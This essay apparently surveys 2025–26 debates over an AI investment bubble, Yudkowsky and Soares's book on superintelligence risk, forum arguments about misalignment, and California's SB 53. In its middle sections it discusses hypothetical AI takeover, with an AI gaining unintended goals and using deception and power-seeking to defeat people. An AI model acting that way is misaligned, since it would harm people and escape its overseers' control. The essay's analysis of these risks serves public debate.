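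| ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| successfully implemented them | 5% | 40% |

Eighty percent of the organizations had never run a pilot of a custom tool, so they can't have failed at one. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, pointed out in a long criticism of the report that a quarter of those that had run one succeeded. The 95% figure also leaves out ordinary chatbots, which 40% of organizations had implemented, and the personal AI tools that employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used for work. The report sets these uses aside because they mainly improve individual productivity, not a company's profits.

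The paper's definition of success is unclear because it gives two. Beside the figures, a custom tool counts as successful if users or executives "remarked" on a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and the authors measured returns six months after the pilot. Wiblin considers this an extremely high bar because company software often takes years to pay off. The authors admit that six months is short. But an executive's remark is weak evidence, especially after METR's trial, in which people who felt faster had worked more slowly. The paper could therefore be undercounting or overcounting successes.

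If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin suspects, it represents two or three organizations. Even if the 52 were a random sample, which they weren't, three out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's figure of a quarter is no more certain, since it would rest on about ten pilots.

Hacker News users noticed some of this at the time. In August, a-posteriori complained that readers had to fill in a form to get the report, that it gave little detail on methods and that one author had a startup selling AI agents. The startup is relevant because the report recommends agents that learn and remember as the remedy for failed projects. Another user responded to the figure by saying that their wife, who worked in finance, loved her company's AI tools. Someone correctly replied that she might work for one of the companies in the 5%.

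The better comments were about where the technology would be profitable. In the thread on *95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*, submitted by amirkabbara, which had 206 points after three days, K0nserv argued that language models suit jobs in which mistakes, especially omissions, do little harm, because a person checking the output can't see what the model left out. jbreckmckye agreed and concluded that AI was "a good $50 billion industry but not a $5 trillion industry". zubiaur replied that one client's AI-aided process was 11 times faster than the old one and more accurate. Both commenters could be right. jbreckmckye had made up the dollar figures for effect, but the comment separates the value of the technology from the price of the shares, a distinction that the 95% figure obscured.

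### Altman's remark and the circular deals

Asked about a bubble that month, Altman said that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI", and also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Fortune (2025) quoted both statements and put OpenAI's value at about $500 billion. *Wall Street isn’t worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Altman warned some investors could get "burnt", while analysts stayed confident and the big technology companies kept raising their spending.

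Altman knew OpenAI's accounts better than any commenter, but his remark was an opinion, and he gave no figure for what AI companies should be worth. Some people found his frankness reassuring. The essay behind the thread *A bubble that knows it's a bubble* (2025) claimed that, for the first time, everyone knew how a bubble plays out. benrutter replied that many people had recognized bubbles as far back as the South Sea Company in 1720 and had invested anyway, hoping to sell in time. benrutter thought such investors make a crash worse because they sell at the first sign of trouble.

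In the autumn the argument moved to deals in which AI companies financed their own customers. In September Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to filling new data centers with millions of Nvidia's chips. Two weeks later OpenAI made a similar agreement with Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025). The Financial Times, quoted in *OpenAI and Nvidia Are at the Centre of a Trillion-Dollar Circular Investment*, counted about $1 trillion of computing deals that OpenAI had signed that year, far more than its revenue. That total covers years of commitments, and OpenAI had not yet spent most of it.

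One commenter was reminded of the early 2000s, when big websites reported profits from advertising they had largely sold to each other. qaq mentioned telephone companies that swapped network capacity in the same period. Both commenters suspect that the sales are partly fictitious.

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records $10 billion in sales, but it has in effect traded chips for shares in OpenAI. The best defense of such a deal is that the chips exist and do work people want, which wasn't true of much of the swapped advertising. But Nvidia's sales are then little evidence of whether OpenAI's customers will ever pay enough to cover the chips. If they don't, Nvidia loses a customer and the value of its stake at the same time.

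Outsiders can't easily measure this effect. Nvidia considers many of its deals too small to report individually, as Fortune (2025) explained. It has also invested in cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them to OpenAI. Users therefore had good reason to call the sales figures hard to interpret, but much less basis for saying how much of the demand was real.

### Overinvestment and usefulness

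The dot-com crash of 2000 is the usual example of a bubble in a technology that proved useful. One commenter recalled that Pets.com, which sold pet supplies online, was a laughing stock for years, and that Chewy now runs the same business successfully. Similarly, the grocery service Webvan failed and Instacart later succeeded. Investors in the earlier companies still lost their money, so showing that AI is useful is not enough to justify today's prices.

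chasd00 remembered the cheap office chairs and Cisco routers that failed startups left behind, and looked forward to discounted AI chips. But an AI crash might leave less for later companies to use than the dot-com crash did, because chips go out of date in a few years, while the fiber-optic cable laid in the 1990s could carry traffic for decades. A list of ideas that eventually worked also leaves out the ones that never did. The dot-com case shows that a technology can attract too much investment and still be useful, but it doesn't show that AI will repay what companies are spending on it.

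By late 2026, it was still unclear from the markets whether AI was a bubble. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest IPO on record and closed its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). But an index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Reuters attributed a one-day fall in tech stocks to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026).

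In 2025, people who thought AI was a bubble could cite both events as evidence, since record offerings are common near the top of a boom and falling prices may be the start of the crash. Those who believed in AI could see the offering as confirmation and the fall as a brief panic. Several years of AI companies' profits after the cost of their chips would be better evidence, but nobody had that yet.

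## Reasoning about future catastrophe: the book and California's SB 53

Company accounts may eventually settle the argument about a bubble, but the only direct way to test whether a future AI will kill everyone is to build it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tries to answer the question by reasoning. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies this danger, and Soares is its president.

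### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Engineers set up billions of adjustable numbers, and a training process changes them until the model's output scores well. The engineers don't write out the model's behavior as they would for an ordinary program, and they can read every number without learning why the model acts as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call such an AI "grown" rather than crafted.

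The next step in the book's argument is that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend, because it rewards behavior, and many different goals can lead to the same behavior during training. The book's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people now manufacture sweeteners that supply none. In a November discussion of the book, the user coppsilgold similarly pointed to the brain's dopamine system, which helped our ancestors survive and also makes drug addiction possible. An AI that was helpful throughout its training might likewise turn out to have other goals once it had more power and options.

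Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would then defeat us. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to playing chess against the program Stockfish: you can be sure you will lose without knowing which moves will beat you. Even without hating anyone, the AI would want resources that people need to live, and it wouldn't care about the people.

The authors conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. On the page for their *March to Stop Superintelligence*, they limit the claim to AI made with "anything remotely like current techniques", so it might not cover a very different method. They want an international treaty, possibly with an exception for narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Their book proposes that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international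 monitoring, and that governments bomb unregistered data centers if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers sample wording and acknowledges that its authors aren't experts in international law. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's research to describe a similar plan, with an international body to monitor AI, a ban on large training runs and limits on research. It cites arms control agreements as precedents, but acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling dangerous AI work from harmless work.

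The title claims near certainty, and that is harder to defend than the claim that the danger is serious. Suppose somebody does build a superintelligence with current techniques. On the book's account, the probability of extinction is then

$$P(M) \times P(D \mid M) \times P(E \mid M, D)$$

where $M$ means that the AI's goals conflict with ours, $D$ that it defeats us and $E$ that everyone then dies. If each factor is 90%, the result is about 73%. If each is 50%, it is 12.5%, which is far from "everyone dies" but would still be an intolerable risk to most people. Even the last factor is in dispute. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, reported wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but less agreement that this would mean extinction.

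### Two threads about the book

jimrandomh submitted the book's website to Hacker News in the thread "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". It had 7 points and two comments in a copy on Frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News, from February 2026. One commenter, A_D_E_P_T, found the chapters on language models shallow but called the book "interesting and excellent". A_D_E_P_T was not entirely convinced, suspecting "a missing step or two in their reasoning", though without naming the step. The other, man8alexd, called the book's account of the Chernobyl disaster "half-bullshit". According to man8alexd, the reactor had too much cooling rather than too little, and nobody in the control room sensed trouble before the explosion. If so, the authors were careless, but none of the steps above depends on what happened at Chernobyl.

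Seven points is a poor measure of interest in the book, because users argued about it at length elsewhere. The thread *Why "everyone dies" gets AGI all wrong* (2025) had 165 comments on 2 November and, according to Frontpage, 89 points about ten hours after it opened. Users were discussing Ben Goertzel's reply to the book. Goertzel helped popularize the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He was once head of research at Yudkowsky's institute and now leads a project to build AGI, so he knows the argument well and has a stake in its being wrong. He thought AGI might arrive by about 2029, and his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about what would happen after that.

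### Whether intelligence brings good values

Yudkowsky has long argued that intelligence and values are independent, so a very capable mind could pursue almost any goal. Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, accepted this in theory but said that in practice "certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of value systems". He pointed out that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate, and that people extend their compassion further than other mammals do. Training also influences how language models behave, which he took as a sign that AI can learn values. Finally, he said developers will start with some version of human values rather than pick a mind at random from all possible minds.

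The comparison with animals is the weakest part of this argument. hshdhdhj4444 pointed out that people breed and kill more than 80 billion land animals for food, a discouraging example of how an intelligent species treats weaker ones. jandrewrogers, who also rejected much of Yudkowsky's case, added that all animals share one evolutionary history and that an AI with a different origin needn't follow the same pattern.

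lukeschlather had a better objection. An AI that starts out wanting to make paperclips (a stock example in this debate) won't end up killing everyone by accident, lukeschlather argued, because somebody would first have to train it to lie, hide things and amass power. rafabulsing replied that nobody has to train this in, since deception is useful for almost any goal and an intelligent enough AI will notice. mitthrowaway2 compared the AI to a shepherd, who needs no inborn urge to kill wolves and does it because he wants to keep his sheep.

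The shepherd example shows how a harmless goal can lead to a harmful plan, but it only works because the shepherd doesn't value the wolves. An AI that did value people would have a reason to choose another plan. The dispute therefore depends on whether training can reliably make an AI value people. Goertzel's evidence from language models is relevant, but it shows only that training changes behavior in the situations people have tried, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about new situations in which the AI has far more power. czl suggested that alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) might improve along with intelligence, so that it never falls too far behind. That could work if each AI helped align the next, but only if the first was trustworthy.

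Other users thought an AI could do great harm while pursuing exactly the goals its owners gave it. The user roughly wrote that compassionate people behave very differently as soldiers, insurance agents or chief executives, and that we should expect the same of AI unless we reward better behavior. Animats predicted that competition would force companies to put AI in charge once it ran them better than people did, and that the AI would serve shareholders.

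adastra22 objected to alignment itself. If an AI is conscious, giving it values that serve its makers and then preventing those values from changing is a kind of slavery. mitthrowaway2 answered that Yudkowsky doesn't believe anyone could enslave a superintelligence, and wants its values to be close enough to ours that we would like the future it chose. This answers the charge of wanting a slave, but not the complaint about fixing another mind's values for good.

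### Whether today's models lead there

"We're nowhere close to AGI and don't have a clue how to get there," sublinear wrote. delichon replied that you can't know you are nowhere near AGI without some clue about where it is. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that AGI is close.

827a gave up on the audiobook after about an hour, complaining that it assumed without argument that language models would kill us. Several users said this misread the book. mquander explained that Yudkowsky sees language models as a stepping stone to the dangerous AI. mitthrowaway2 guessed that somebody who wanted to build AGI in 2010 would have been lucky to raise $10 million, while investors were now handing out $100 billion or more, and the money was drawing talented people into the search for better designs. The book's argument could therefore hold even if language models turned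 out to be a dead end. One reader of Goertzel's article gave a system based on language models a 1% chance of ever reaching reliable human-level AGI, but still agreed with the book's claim that nobody could make neural networks safe enough.

jandrewrogers made the most technical objection, saying that the memory needed for optimal learning grows exponentially with the difficulty of the problem. Signals can't cross that memory faster than light, so the learner also slows down as it grows. jandrewrogers concluded that sudden runaway improvement in AI was physically impossible, but gave no references when another user asked for some. Even if this is correct, the limit applies to an optimal learner, and the book's argument requires only one that is much better than people. jandrewrogers accepted that silicon could probably beat the brain in some important ways, so the objection is mainly to sudden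 runaway improvement.

hunterpayne suspected that every problem has a model of ideal size, beyond which errors increase, and that for general intelligence the ideal might be about the size of a human brain. czl asked whether hunterpayne had studied machine learning before the discovery of double descent. In double descent, errors do rise as a model grows past a certain size, but they fall again as it grows further, so an early rise is no proof of a ceiling.

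Later results, such as the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, have made sublinear's position harder to defend. Some users had taken GPT-5's modest gains as evidence against a runaway, but that evidence seems weaker given the rise. Still, a system that completes under half of the index's freelance projects isn't a superintelligence, and the trend can't show where progress will stop.

### What could count as evidence

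Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers almost no empirical evidence. Critics accuse their company of helping to destroy the world. Yudkowsky's record also counts against him. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalled that he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

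Demanding an experiment would be unreasonable here, and people sometimes reason reliably about things that have never happened. A commenter in the November thread, hollerith, gave the example of the Los Alamos scientists, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion before setting it off. They could do this because they had a well-tested theory. As hollerith pointed out, AI companies have nothing like it for predicting what a large training run will produce. hollerith took this as a reason to regulate them. It is also a reason to doubt the near certainty in the book's title, because Yudkowsky and Soares have no such theory either. Lawfare's review called their central thesis unproven.

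### Doom as marketing, and the harms of today

In 2025 some people suspected that talk of extinction helped AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. In the November thread, adastra22 made the related charge that OpenAI's Sam Altman really wanted regulatory capture (rules that protect established companies from competitors) and gave "lip service" to the danger to get it. Goertzel feared that panic would lead to rules that gave a small elite control of AI.

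The charge fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, whether or not it fits Altman. They want to ban what the companies are trying to build, and Goertzel, who has known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s, had no doubt that Yudkowsky believes his own message. Sincere warnings could still help the companies, as godelski, who works on the design of AI models, had argued in an August thread before the book came out. godelski's reasoning was that if AI is a weapon of mass destruction, neither the United States nor China can let the other get it first, so stories of doom make both rush to build it. empiricus replied that doom was probably the only argument for slowing the race.

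Which of them is right depends on what governments come to believe. A government that thinks AI is a weapon it can control has a reason to race, but one that accepts the book's argument doesn't, because a superintelligence would kill the winner too. The worst case may be a government that believes AI will be immensely powerful but not that it would kill the winner. godelski proposed that rival countries develop AI together and treat secret programs as acts of aggression. That would need much the same inspections as the treaty.

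Goertzel also complained that talk of doom distracts from nearer problems. He worried most about a transition in which automation destroys jobs faster than new ones appear, bringing terrorism and repression. In the thread, zzzeek was more afraid of fake videos that television news presents as real, and drivebyhooting was more afraid of a handful of companies taking control of the future.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* contains an older reply to this complaint. Climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, but nobody would conclude from this that a famine in 2100 is nothing to worry about. A reader, Eugene Norman, objected that future climate change is more of the same process, while today's AI may never lead to superintelligence. His objection is a reason to think the later danger is less likely, but the earlier harms still aren't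 a reason to ignore it. Present and future harms do compete for money and political attention. A worldwide halt would be enormously expensive if the danger were imaginary, but a law requiring rich companies to publish their safety plans takes very little away from work on jobs or fake videos.

### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, 13 days after the book came out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the law filled a gap that Congress had left.

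The law applies to "frontier" models, which it defines by the computing used to train them: more than $10^{26}$ operations, each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier version of the bill set that line at $100 million, as an analysis by the California State Assembly shows. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, large developers must:

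- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days
- regularly send that office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models
- let covered employees report serious dangers without retaliation

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far below extinction, and a cyberattack or a biological weapon could reach it without superintelligence, so the law is relevant even to people who think the book is wrong. The duty to report on internal use matters for the book's scenario, in which an AI might become dangerous before its maker sold it. The public will see only an annual summary of the incident reports, with names left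 out.

Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024) explains that it would have required developers of the most powerful models to make safety assessments. It would also have made them liable if their models caused serious harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Newsom then commissioned a report from experts after the veto, and the three who led it said in the Governor of California's signing statement (2025) that SB 53 moved toward "trust but verify".

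Critics said SB 53 required too little verification. Edwards (2025) noted in *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* that companies must disclose their safety practices but needn't carry out any safety testing. Legislators had also cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and let companies remove trade secrets from their reports, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it is trivial for the largest developers. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* added that a company that discovers a new risk in a model it has released needn't report the details or act on them until harm has occurred. Any earlier warning would probably have to come from its employees. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first real catastrophe would kill everyone,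 so a report 15 days later would be useless.

The claim that the law favors big companies is only partly convincing. These companies did escape audits and liability, and Anthropic supported the bill. But regulatory capture usually means rules that burden small competitors, and the law's revenue threshold exempts those competitors from its heaviest duties. Large companies got a weak law, but that is a different complaint from the one Goertzel and adastra22 were making.

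They also wanted a single set of rules for the whole country. Fortune (2025) reported that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, praised SB 53 but said federal standards were still important to avoid a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI, which hadn't endorsed the bill, welcomed it as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". A patchwork does cost companies money, but federal rules can't protect anyone until Congress passes them. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, thought other states might copy the law unless Congress overrode it.

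### Later laws and the computing threshold

Other states did copy SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it has the same revenue threshold as SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report a critical incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits provide some of the verification that SB 53 lacks.

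SB 53's computing threshold may be a bigger weakness than its fines. Brookings, a think tank, wrote that no current model came within several orders of magnitude of the threshold. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Presumably a few had used more, so the threshold can't have been as remote as Brookings thought, but it still excluded some of the most capable models in the world.

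Kaplan's explanation was that better algorithms, rather than more computing, had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the computing needed after $t$ years to match a model that once took $10^{26}$ operations is

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{6^{t}}$$

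or about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ after two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model with less than 3% of the computing that brings a model under the law. The California Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the law every year, so it could propose a lower threshold or one based on what models can do. A lower number would go out of date in the same way. Tests of ability would follow the danger more closely, but regulators would have to agree on the tests and make sure that developers couldn't game them.
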